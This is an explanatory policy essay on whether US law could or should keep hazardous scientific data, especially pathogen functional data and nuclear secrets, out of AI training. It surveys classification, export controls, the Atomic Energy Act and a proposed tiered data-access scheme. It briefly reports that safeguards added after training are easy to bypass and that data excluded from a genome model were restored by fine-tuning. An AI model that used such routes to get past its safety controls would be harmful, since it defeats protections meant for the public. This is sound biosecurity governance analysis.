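# Should some scientific knowledge be legally off-limits for AI training?

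## What a restriction on training data would restrict

A restriction on AI training data keeps certain material out of the data a model learns from. The proposals discussed here cover scientific information that could enable a model to help someone build a weapon, especially a biological one. Some of this information is already secret, but most is not, and researchers keep publishing more because the same findings are useful for vaccine design and disease surveillance. Whether the law should put any of it off-limits to AI models depends partly on how models learn and partly on how much power the US government already has over information.

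### How a model comes to know something

A trained model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights encode nothing. Developers set them by running the model over a training corpus, a collection of text, sequences or other data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude predicts the next word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. Over trillions of words, these adjustments give the model grammar, facts and much of the reasoning that connects those facts. Models do memorize some passages, but the knowledge is mostly spread across the weights, so nobody can simply delete a document from the finished model.

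Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and the weights of open-weight models are free for anyone to download. Data filtering, the removal of selected material from a corpus before training, affects only what the original developer teaches the model. A later user who finds the missing material can fine-tune the model on it.

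A biological model is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, rather than ordinary text. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* explains that some of these models use architectures similar to those of language models, with DNA in place of words. A general language model can explain a procedure to a novice, while a biological model typically returns a sequence, or a score for how well a sequence is likely to function. These outputs are of little use to anyone without training and a laboratory. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who favors limits on some pathogen data, told Axios that off-the-shelf chatbots are not the worry behind that proposal.

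Biological models also lack a safeguard that chatbots have. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they do not represent a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so most of the safety burden falls on controls outside the model. This is one reason the debate about training data has centered on biology. Another is that a language model learns virology from textbooks, papers and forum posts that repeat the same facts many times, all of which would be a large job to purge, while the most worrying data for a biological model may come from a much smaller number of expensive experiments. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, particularly emphasize functional data, which are measurements that link a pathogen's genetic sequence to traits such as how well it evades immunity. They assume that living systems are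 too complex for a model to predict such traits from sequences alone, but acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness this way and that their scheme would need revision if models generalize well enough from sequence data.

Some developers have voluntarily excluded data from training. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). Some of Bloomfield's co-authors partly reversed this omission by fine-tuning the model.

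The distinction between the two kinds of model is becoming less clear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also discusses agents that connect a language model to biological databases, specialist software or laboratory equipment. Such an agent could look up a dataset that no model had been trained on, and a rule that covered only training would not prevent this.

### Where a rule could apply

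Data pass through several hands before a user gets an answer, and the law could step in at any of them.

A restriction could apply as early as when the data is produced or published. A rule might forbid an experiment, forbid a laboratory to post the results, or even cover the instruments. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* placed export controls on certain advanced machines for analyzing cells and proteins. Its stated reason was that the machines generate large, high-quality biological datasets, which countries of concern could misuse to train AI systems, possibly including systems for biological weapons. The rule limits who abroad may buy the machines but does not restrict their use in American laboratories.

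A law could also regulate how a laboratory holds data. It could let the laboratory produce and keep a dataset but require it to vet users, log their activity, or have them work inside a secure facility and check any results before they leave. Controlled access of this kind already exists for medical records.

A rule could also apply to training itself, by forbidding developers to include certain material in a corpus. This is the most literal meaning of "off-limits for AI training". If the material is public, the rule would have the odd consequence that a company could not train a model on a paper that anyone may read.

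After training, a rule could govern the release of weights. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that US atomic energy law may already do this for nuclear secrets. They suggest that if the public can retrieve such secrets from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might count as secret, but if the model stays on its developer's servers behind working filters, perhaps only its outputs would. Finally, a rule could govern the model's answers to users. A developer can train the model to refuse requests or monitor what people ask, but both leave the knowledge in the model.

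A rule that restricts data before developers can get it affects every model trained afterwards, including those built by careless or foreign developers, but it also burdens scientists, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. A rule applied later avoids burdening scientists, but it has to work again for each new model and does little once someone else controls the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that most writing on AI safety concerns training, weights and outputs, and that proposals to govern data before developers can get it are relatively rare.

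Some controls would come later than any of these and would apply to physical material rather than information. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### What US law already does

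The labels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret come from Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirms that the order still sets the rules. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Basic research "not clearly related to the national security" is exempt. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Officials may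 also classify a compilation of individually harmless items if the combination reveals something new. A training corpus could qualify as such a compilation, but only if it meets the same test of government ownership or control.

Secrecy orders on patent applications go further, because they can silence a private inventor. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the procedure under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is classified, but the 1971 version included inflatable boats. If a reviewing agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, an order bars the inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, from disclosing it. Violators risk fines, prison or loss of the patent. In peacetime the government must renew each order every year. Aftergood's *Invention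 Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Private inventors received only 76 new ones over the preceding five years. However, the government can issue an order only when someone applies for a patent, and people do not ordinarily seek patents on tables of measurements.

Export controls limit sending goods, software and technical information abroad, but they mostly exempt public information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the main export rules do not cover unclassified technology that anyone can obtain and pass on. The exemption includes posting on the open internet and even submitting a "computer-readable dataset" to a journal for publication. The next section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) likewise exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, though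 results that a company decides to keep proprietary can be controlled. The rules therefore stop applying once the owner publishes the data, which is nearly the reverse of what someone worried about training corpora would want. The two narrow exceptions are some encryption software and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, which stay controlled after publication because of what they are.

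The government can also attach conditions to its money. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways. It binds researchers and institutions that take federal life-science funds, and violators can lose eligibility for up to five years. Institutions without such funds are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal money. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping the research at every US entity would require a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that earlier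 policies did not cover research without federal funding either. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing AI models and using them to design new agents, unless a listed foreign entity of concern takes part. It does apply once someone proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory.

Finally, some criminal laws depend on intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains that the main federal offense is teaching or distributing information about making or using an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, either intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence or knowing that the recipient plans to. It can therefore be a crime to email an accomplice the same text that a library can lawfully keep on its shelves. Neither a virologist who posts data for colleagues nor a developer who collects it for training has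 a guilty purpose.

Each of these tools depends on something besides the content of the information: government ownership, a patent application, an export, a grant, or a criminal purpose. Atomic energy law restricts information based on content alone. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that nuclear information within the statute's definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it without government help.

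### One dataset, three origins

Suppose a laboratory has compiled measurements of how variants of a virus behave. Public health officials would want the data, but so might someone who wanted a biological model to design a worse virus. The legal tools for restricting the data depend heavily on who ran the laboratory.

| Legal tool | Federal laboratory | University with a federal grant | Company with no federal money |
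|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | Yes, if an official can describe the damage | Only if the government owns or controls the data, or had the university produce them | No |
| 2026 research-funding policy | Yes, if the experiment counts as dangerous | Yes, if the experiment counts as dangerous | No, only encouragement |
| Patent secrecy order | Only after a patent application | Only after a patent application | Only after a patent application |
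| Export controls | Only for controlled, unpublished data going abroad | Rarely, if the researchers mean to publish | Only for controlled, proprietary data going abroad |
| Criminal law on weapons information | Only with a criminal purpose | Only with a criminal purpose | Only with a criminal purpose |
| A rule based on subject matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Federal laboratories are the easy case because an agency can review its own scientists' papers before publication. But once an agency has properly declassified and released information, Obama's order permits reclassification only if, among other things, the government can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The government could hardly do that with a dataset that developers around the world have already copied.

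The university's case depends largely on what the experiment was, because the funding policy mainly governs experiments and only secondarily the files they produce. If the researchers made the variants more dangerous, they should not have had the grant. If they only measured variants that occur in nature, the policy may not apply, and they can publish. Another federally funded group could then train a model on the results, because that work would be purely computational.

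The company is the least restricted. It may keep the dataset, sell it to an American AI developer or post it online, and posting it would take the data outside the export rules. None of the existing tools regulates training itself, whichever laboratory the data came from. Once the measurements are lawfully public, a developer may add them to a training corpus.

### The main positions

Supporters of classification by law would extend the atomic energy approach to other hazardous science, so that the most dangerous findings would be secret no matter who made them. Bloomfield and colleagues would instead have Congress control access to a narrow class of newly created pathogen data in both private and public laboratories, with the data sorted into tiers called Biosecurity Data Levels. Opponents of legal limits on what models may learn argue that such limits would harm science and free expression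 more than they could improve safety. Others would leave the choice to developers, some of whom already filter their data voluntarily. Zhang and Henderson describe how far nuclear secrecy law might extend to AI, and end by suggesting that governments should perhaps focus on downstream interventions instead of information.

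## The case for classification by law: the Restricted Data model

If the privately funded company in the virus example had instead worked out the details of a nuclear weapon, publishing them could be a serious federal crime under the Atomic Energy Act. This makes the Act the natural template for anyone who wants the law to keep other hazardous science away from AI models.

### From "all data" to born secret

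Congress passed the first version of the Act in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The original bill, which Senator McMahon had introduced the previous December, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Quist recounts that Congress dropped this distinction because it was too hard to draw. One witness told senators that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Legislators also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 protected nuclear information well enough, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada added to their concern. The final text covered both kinds of information, defining Restricted Data as "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power.

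The replacement Act of 1954, which is still in force, changed the definition only slightly. It added the design of weapons, and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and "power" with "energy". The current definition, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* reproduces, excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

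The born-secret doctrine follows from this structure. The definition covers all information on the subject until the government releases it, so a new finding is Restricted Data before any official has read it. Quist notes that the Act never calls Restricted Data "classified", but its provisions for declassifying the data imply that it is. The assumption was that a nuclear discovery might matter so much to national security that it had to be controlled immediately.

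Quist describes one exception, which covers most new methods of separating isotopes. Researchers may work on these methods openly until the work shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material, so the information becomes classified at what Quist calls "adolescence" rather than at birth.

Current regulations soften the doctrine further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information within the definition is presumed secret only until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides. To keep it secret, the director must find that its release could be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Code's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are related categories) requires the director to weigh factors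 including the help that publication would give to adversaries or terrorists, the benefit to public welfare, and whether the information is already so widely known among knowledgeable people that secrecy would discredit the whole system. The director may not classify information if there is significant doubt. The initial presumption is secrecy for detailed weapon designs and openness for basic science, including biology and medicine.

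These limits are mostly in regulations, which are easier to change than a statute. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed conditional expiry dates for a group of the department's regulations, and a companion rule listed the nuclear classification regulations among them. If those regulations lapsed, the statute's "all data" definition would remain.

### Release and access

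The 1946 Act let the Atomic Energy Commission, whose classification powers now belong to the Energy Department, release information only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. Quist calls this a severe test. By 1954 American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress relaxed the test to whether publication posed "undue risk", which lets officials accept some danger in return for a benefit. Congress made this change even though officials and scientists widely agreed that having reactors would bring a country closer to a bomb.

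The U.S. Code also requires continuous review of what could be released, and the regulations require the Energy Department to recheck its classification guides at least every five years. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move information about the military use of nuclear weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. A leak does not automatically declassify anything, although the Energy Department will consider declassification if the leak is credible enough. Restricted Data also does not become public automatically after a set number of years.

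Before anyone gets access to Restricted Data, the U.S. Code generally requires an investigation of the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and a finding that access will not endanger the common defense and security. Contractors and licensees must agree in writing to deny access to anyone who has not met these requirements. Quist points out that the Act does not forbid private researchers to generate Restricted Data, but someone who did so without a clearance might not be allowed to keep it.

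### What the Act punishes

The main crimes are communicating and acquiring Restricted Data, and both depend on the person's state of mind. The table combines the U.S. Code's provisions on these crimes with its separate offense for insiders.

| Offense | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating with intent | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
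| Communicating with reason to believe | Anyone | Reason to believe that the data will be used for either of those ends | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| Acquiring | Anyone | The same intent as in the first row | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| Disclosure by insiders | Present and former federal employees, service members, contractors, licensees and their staff | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient lacks authorization | A $12,500 fine |

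The two communication crimes apply to people who obtained the information lawfully as well as to thieves. For both crimes, an advantage to "any foreign nation" is enough, even if that nation is not an enemy. Acquiring the data is a crime only with actual intent, so a person who merely should have known better commits no offense by receiving them. Prosecutors have ten years to bring any of the first three charges.

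The Atomic Energy Act lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate it. This is probably more useful than punishment, because information can't be taken back once it is released. The government used this power in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

### Private research and the SILEX decision

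Under the regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that private people produce without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, although the notice need not give any details.

According to Quist, the department first used this procedure on June 26, 2001, when the Secretary determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) was Restricted Data. SILEX uses lasers to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that reactors and some bombs need. The decision shows that the department has applied the Act to private work in practice.

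Before then, the government had usually got its way by asking. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, another way to enrich uranium, and they did. Quist counts the *Progressive* lawsuit as the only time the government had gone to court against a private party that refused. This record is weak evidence of how an unwilling AI developer would fare, because the centrifuge companies had been working under government access permits and so had more reason than most to comply.

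The status of private information before the Secretary signs is also unclear. Quist reads the statute as making it Restricted Data from the start. But under the regulations, the department "may classify" such information, which suggests that it could also decide not to. If an AI model produced a weapon design, the design's status would be uncertain until an official had looked at it.

### Could a model already contain nuclear secrets?

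Zhang and Henderson argue that nuclear information may not need a new law, because the existing one could already cover AI. A design that a model worked out could be Restricted Data, and giving it to a user might count as communicating it. They think the developer would probably be liable even if the model had drawn only on public sources. They note that in the *Progressive* case, the government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had published together. Language models routinely combine information from many sources.

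They add that if open weights can be secret, perhaps only the weights that hold the nuclear information would be. They suggest that the law may already put "a hard stop" to releasing some models, since developers cannot take back downloaded weights and safeguards added after training are fairly easy to bypass.

Even if all of this is right, the Act hardly restricts training. Suppose a developer unknowingly scrapes a leaked weapon document into its training corpus. The developer has acquired Restricted Data, but without the intent that makes acquisition a crime. Training a model on the document also does not communicate it to any "individual or person." Zhang and Henderson's theory is about a model's outputs, so it does not directly support a rule about training data. A developer might still filter its corpus to avoid liability later.

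### What a developer has reason to believe

The state-of-mind requirement is probably the largest obstacle to the theory. Few developers intend to injure the United States, so the government would have to show that they had reason to believe someone would use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson reply that the *Progressive* judge seemed to assume this requirement was met once the government had shown that the information could be harmful. They add that developers have publicly warned about such dangers. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

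This evidence seems thin. The *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts, as Zhang and Henderson acknowledge. The statute also requires reason to believe that the data "will be" used to cause injury or give a foreign nation an advantage. A general warning that future models could be dangerous falls short of that standard, especially if the developer has trained its model to refuse weapons questions. Treating warnings as proof of guilt would also punish the developers who are most candid about risk. The case would be stronger against a developer that tested a model, found a working design in its answers and released the weights anyway.

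The offense for insiders may fit some AI companies better. It covers contractors of any federal agency and their employees, which on its face includes a company that sells its models to the government. It does not require the offender to intend or expect injury. It does require the company to communicate the data "knowingly", with reason to believe that they were Restricted Data, and a developer that had no idea what its model contained could deny both. That defense would be much weaker after an official warning. The $12,500 fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but a violation of any provision of the Act can justify an injunction, which could block a model's release.

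### Facts that are already public

A language model gets most of its information about nuclear physics from public text, much of which the regulations leave unrestricted. They presume openness for general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material, the generic effects of nuclear weapons and the ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium. The department also may not newly classify information widely available in the open literature in a subject it has already declassified. A model that repeats a physics textbook is therefore not revealing Restricted Data.

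But public availability is not a complete defense. A leak does not declassify information, and a new combination of public facts can be classified even when the separate facts are not. Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources. The government classified the design. Zhang and Henderson wrote that the risk of breaking the law would grow as models approached the abilities of physics students like Phillips, a level that the best models have since passed.

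The Phillips case supports the view that the Act can cover a model's synthesis of public facts. But it also suggests that secrecy offered limited protection decades before language models existed, since a determined student could already do much of the design on paper.

### Whether weights are data

Nobody can read a weapon design directly off a file of model weights, but the regulations distinguish information from the matter that carries it. Information means facts, data or knowledge. Matter includes any representation of information "regardless of physical form or characteristics", and it is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information, whether it is physical or electronic.

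On these definitions, the weights do not have to be data themselves. They only have to contain or reveal Restricted Data, and weights that reliably return a secret design when a user asks for it would seem to qualify. An encrypted document is also unreadable without the right tool, and it is hard to believe that encryption would remove it from the category. (The word "model" does appear in the statute's list of things that can incorporate Restricted Data, but Congress wrote that list in the 1950s, so the word proves very little.)

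Applying this to a real model would be difficult. A classification officer can black out a paragraph in a document, but a model's knowledge is spread across its weights. Zhang and Henderson's idea of classifying only the weights responsible for the restricted knowledge may therefore be impractical, and the whole file would probably have to be classified. Access rules meant for locked filing cabinets would then apply to it, and most of the engineers who built the model would lack the required clearances.

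A harder case is a model that has never stored a secret but is good enough at physics to derive one. If the ability to derive Restricted Data counts as containing it, every sufficiently capable general model becomes classified matter, even if its developer kept Restricted Data out of the training corpus. If it does not count, a developer could release a model that designs weapons from first principles, and only its answers would be secret. Nobody has had to settle this question under the Act for human physicists, because a physicist's brain cannot be copied and distributed online. Zhang and Henderson raise a version of this problem when they ask at what point secrecy would begin for AI systems that do research on their own and use tools to reconstruct secrets.

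### What developers can find out

Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to say when a model raises a nuclear secrecy question and to tell developers how to test for it. They worry that private conversations with officials might work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller developers. They also say the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a suspect model's outputs.

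The general regulations apply to any person who generates information that could be Restricted Data, though their definitions do not mention AI models. Anyone may write to the Director of Classification with a question about the rules, and the office tries to answer within 60 days. Members of the public may also propose that the department declassify something.

These channels would be inadequate for a developer who wanted to filter a corpus, because the developer would have to remove secrets without a list of them. The classification guides that specify what is secret go only to people who need them. Officials with access to Restricted Data may not confirm whether suspected secrets in the open literature are classified or even accurate, because confirmation could do more damage than the original publication. Cleared government staff could test the finished model in private and report only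 whether it passed, but the developer would still not know which parts of the corpus contained secrets.

### A proposal to classify AI research

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) would use the Atomic Energy Act as a model for governing a different subject, research on how to build AI. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They fear that published research methods could help malicious actors, speed the arrival of superhuman systems that nobody can control, or benefit rival countries. They compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

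Under Mark and Scher's scheme, Congress would authorize agencies to classify sensitive AI research, including private research. Scientists could publish findings only after the government declassified them, and unauthorized publication would carry consequences similar to those for leaking other classified information. No agency currently has this authority. They argue that Congress would have to grant it explicitly, because courts now expect clear authorization before an agency regulates a matter of major economic or political importance. They also expect the scheme to be challenged under the First Amendment as a prior restraint.

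Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy, but say their paper does not "specifically endorse prioritizing" it. They also acknowledge that the nuclear comparison weakens. A government that fails to keep a bomb design secret can still guard the uranium, but AI development needs far less specialized material, and people can share research from a home computer. They conclude that monitoring would be extremely difficult without a robust classification scheme, and they describe the legal footing of such a scheme as "unsteady".

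Mark and Scher's proposal would not restrict what goes into a training corpus. A new method for training models more efficiently might become secret, but a table of virus measurements would remain open to any developer. They also discuss a licensing system for training and releasing models, which comes closer to restricting training data because a regulator could in principle make the contents of the corpus a condition of approval.

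### What a law for training data would say

None of these four authors proposes a born-secret law for training data. Zhang and Henderson interpret a law that already exists, and Mark and Scher want to classify a different kind of information. The Energy Department could not create such a regime by itself, because the Atomic Energy Act denies it any power to restrict information beyond what Congress has granted. A statute that followed the Act closely, with pathogen data in place of nuclear data, would need roughly these provisions:

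1. A definition covering "all data" that link genetic changes in listed pathogens to a greater ability to spread, cause severe disease or evade immunity, except data that the responsible agency has released.
2. A presumption that new data within the definition are secret until the agency decides, with a written decision by a senior official for private work.
3. Access only for people whom the government has investigated and approved.
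4. Penalties for communicating the data with intent to cause harm, or with reason to believe that harm will follow.
5. A ban on putting the data into the training corpus of any model that unapproved people can use, and on releasing weights that reveal them.
6. A power to seek an injunction before a dataset or a model goes out.
7. Continuous review, with release whenever publication would pose no undue risk.

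The fifth provision has no counterpart in the Atomic Energy Act and would account for most of the effect on AI. The other provisions would support it by keeping the data out of public repositories, where any developer in the world could copy them.

The argument for such a law rests mainly on timing. Under the ordinary classification system, an official has to notice information and have authority over it before it becomes secret. A laboratory can upload a dataset in minutes, and once developers have copied it, classifying it achieves little. A born-secret rule applies from the first measurement, whoever funded the research.

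The first provision would be the hardest to write. Congress failed to separate basic from technical information in 1946, and the line would be harder to draw here because the same measurements also serve vaccine design. Quist observes that for many years after the war, most American nuclear information originated in the government's own facilities, and the government owned essentially all of the country's fissionable material. This made the original Act tolerable, since its born-secret rule changed little for people outside those facilities, who had almost nothing to publish. Pathogen data, by contrast, come from universities, hospitals and companies in many countries. A born-secret law would impose secrecy on American scientists who have never held a clearance and may not realize that a routine result falls within the definition.

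The isotope-separation exception suggests a milder version, in which data would become secret only once they showed a defined level of danger. Most biologists would never encounter the law. But somebody would have to recognize the danger before the data were posted, and the born-secret doctrine was meant to avoid having to wait for that.

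## The case for controlled access to a narrow class of new pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues would require the scientist in charge of an experiment to classify its data by hazard before collecting any. Approved researchers could still work with the most hazardous pathogen data, which, unlike nuclear data, would not become secret. Controls would tighten as the hazard grows, and the vast majority of biological data would stay open to everyone.

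Two overlapping papers proposed controlled access in February 2026. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, called on governments, life-science funders and other organizations to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The longer *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which shares six authors with the *Science* article, describes the proposed tiers and institutions in more detail.

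### From Asilomar to the proposal

The proposal grew out of a February 2025 summit in California marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. The original conference ended with a single statement, which became the blueprint for federal safety guidelines. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the anniversary summit instead led to 27 "entreaties", each of which needed endorsements from at least a tenth of the attendees.

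One of these entreaties, on AI, suggested a system of "data access levels" that would sort AI models by risk, but warned that the levels would be insufficient without other measures, such as vetting users. Its abstract, Bromberg's *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, acknowledged that many of the safeguards under discussion did not exist yet or had not been adequately evaluated.

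More than 100 researchers endorsed the general call for controls, including four who co-wrote the *Science* article. Axios incorrectly reported that they had endorsed the later framework. Their support is evidence that many biologists take the problem seriously, but it offers little evidence on whether they would accept these particular tiers.

Participants at the summit also discussed Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left certain viruses out of its training data. Rice University reports that within a month of the model's publication, a user had put pathogen data back in and posted the altered version online.

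### Why control the data

Bloomfield told Fordham Now, a university news site, that regulating biological models directly would be hard because building them is becoming cheap and many groups can do it. Producing pathogen data costs more and requires more expertise, so fewer laboratories would need oversight.

The proposal covers only new data, since nobody can withdraw a dataset from the open web. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also favors managing access to the very large datasets that scientists will generate in the coming years. Yassif leaves open whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough, or whether controls would have to cover much more of biology.

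Data controls could also make open-weight models safer to release. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers can worry less about releasing them if the data needed for harmful fine-tuning are hard to get. Restricting a small amount of data might therefore avoid the need to restrict many models.

How strict the controls need to be depends on whom they are meant to stop. Pannu, a co-author of both papers, said in *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast, that small groups and lone actors are a greater concern than governments. A pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a government, Pannu said, because it is hard to target and the government would have to secretly vaccinate its own population in advance. Pannu thinks that even minor barriers would help because the current default is anonymous download.

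This seems right, but it means the controls matter mainly for attackers who have the skill to use a biological model and a laboratory but lack both the means to produce the data and the credentials to get approved. It is unclear how many such people there are. A malicious scientist at a respected institution might pass the vetting, and the scheme would then have to rely on monitoring.

### The five levels

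Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) sort data by what an AI model could learn from it. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated, so a laboratory's biosafety level does not determine the level of its data. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary. In general terms, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Data | Access | Main technical controls |
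|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Activity logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behavior |
| BDL-2 | Functional data on virus families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited identity | The above, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
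| BDL-3 | Functional data on virus families likely to infect humans, such as how they spread or evade immunity | Approval of the specific use | The above, inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than known natural strains, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | The above, with further identity checks and records of where data came from |

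If the laboratory studying variants of a virus only sequences them, the results belong in BDL-1. If the virus belongs to a family that infects humans and the laboratory measures how well natural variants evade immunity, the data belong in BDL-3. Measurements on variants that evade immunity better than any known natural strain could reach BDL-4. The level would be the same whoever ran the laboratory.

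Some of the technical controls are familiar from banking and corporate security. An alert might go off when a user suddenly downloads far more than usual, or makes a large download a week before leaving a job. A provider could plant decoys, such as a realistic record of a protein that could never fold, and opening one would attract attention. Watermarks would hide an identifier in the data so officials could trace a leak.

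Several of these tools are not ready. Watermarks may not survive editing, and systems that recognize people by how they type need months of observation. The scheme also calls for confidential computing at BDL-3 and above, which uses special hardware to hide data even from system administrators. But Bloomfield and colleagues say that hiding data durably during research is an unsolved problem that "may be very difficult or impossible". At least at first, the top tiers would therefore depend on vetting people and keeping the data in one place.

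The word "narrow" also fits some levels better than others. Nathan Labenz, host of Cognitive Revolution, cites an estimate that the controls would affect about 1% of data, which he describes as data that connect sequences to dangerous properties. That description fits BDL-2 and above. BDL-1 would include every new genome of a virus that infects an animal, plant or fungus, so it would cover much routine disease surveillance.

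However, BDL-1 controls could be light. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) notes that GISAID, a database of pathogen genomes, already requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. If BDL-1 required something similar, many virologists would hardly notice the change.

### Working on data that nobody can take away

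Scientists usually download a dataset and analyze it on a local computer, so the provider loses control of the copy. In a trusted research environment, the data stay on a secure system, and scientists send their code there to run.

The researcher and the institution first sign an agreement that limits the project to purposes in the public interest. The researcher logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, then submits a program. The program runs on an isolated machine that accepts no connections from the internet. A checker inspects the results for anything sensitive before they leave. Some environments also publish a log of every job run on the real data.

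Health researchers have used such systems for years. Pannu told Cognitive Revolution that OpenSAFELY, which British researchers set up in 2020, holds clinical data on 95% of the UK population. Researchers can analyze the records without seeing them. The *Science* article cites All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research program, as another precedent for tiered access.

These precedents show that scientists can do useful work on data they never possess. They are less informative about AI, because training a model produces a file of weights that may carry much of what was in the data, whereas someone studying heart disease usually needs a table of statistics. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called biological AI tools simply a condensed form of their training data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid users to export the raw weights of models trained on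 the most hazardous content. They concede that existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, which might require special computing clusters or partnerships with large cloud companies.

Checking the results would be harder too. A privacy checker asks whether a table could identify a patient, but a vaccine designer may want to take out a protein sequence, and the checker would then have to judge whether it could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest an environment could release only statistics and vetted summaries. That would be safer, but it would make the environment much less useful for design.

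Secure environments could still benefit scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues expect common standards to improve the quality of training data, whose inconsistency has slowed the development of biological models. EBRC (2026), a memo from a consortium of engineering biologists, argues that tiered access to federal data, which are scattered across many repositories, "makes opening data safe". On this view, the government could give approved users some data that it would otherwise have to withhold from everyone.

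### Who would decide

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would turn the general levels into rules that a laboratory could apply by looking up the virus family, the traits under study and the quantity of data. It would review the rules regularly.

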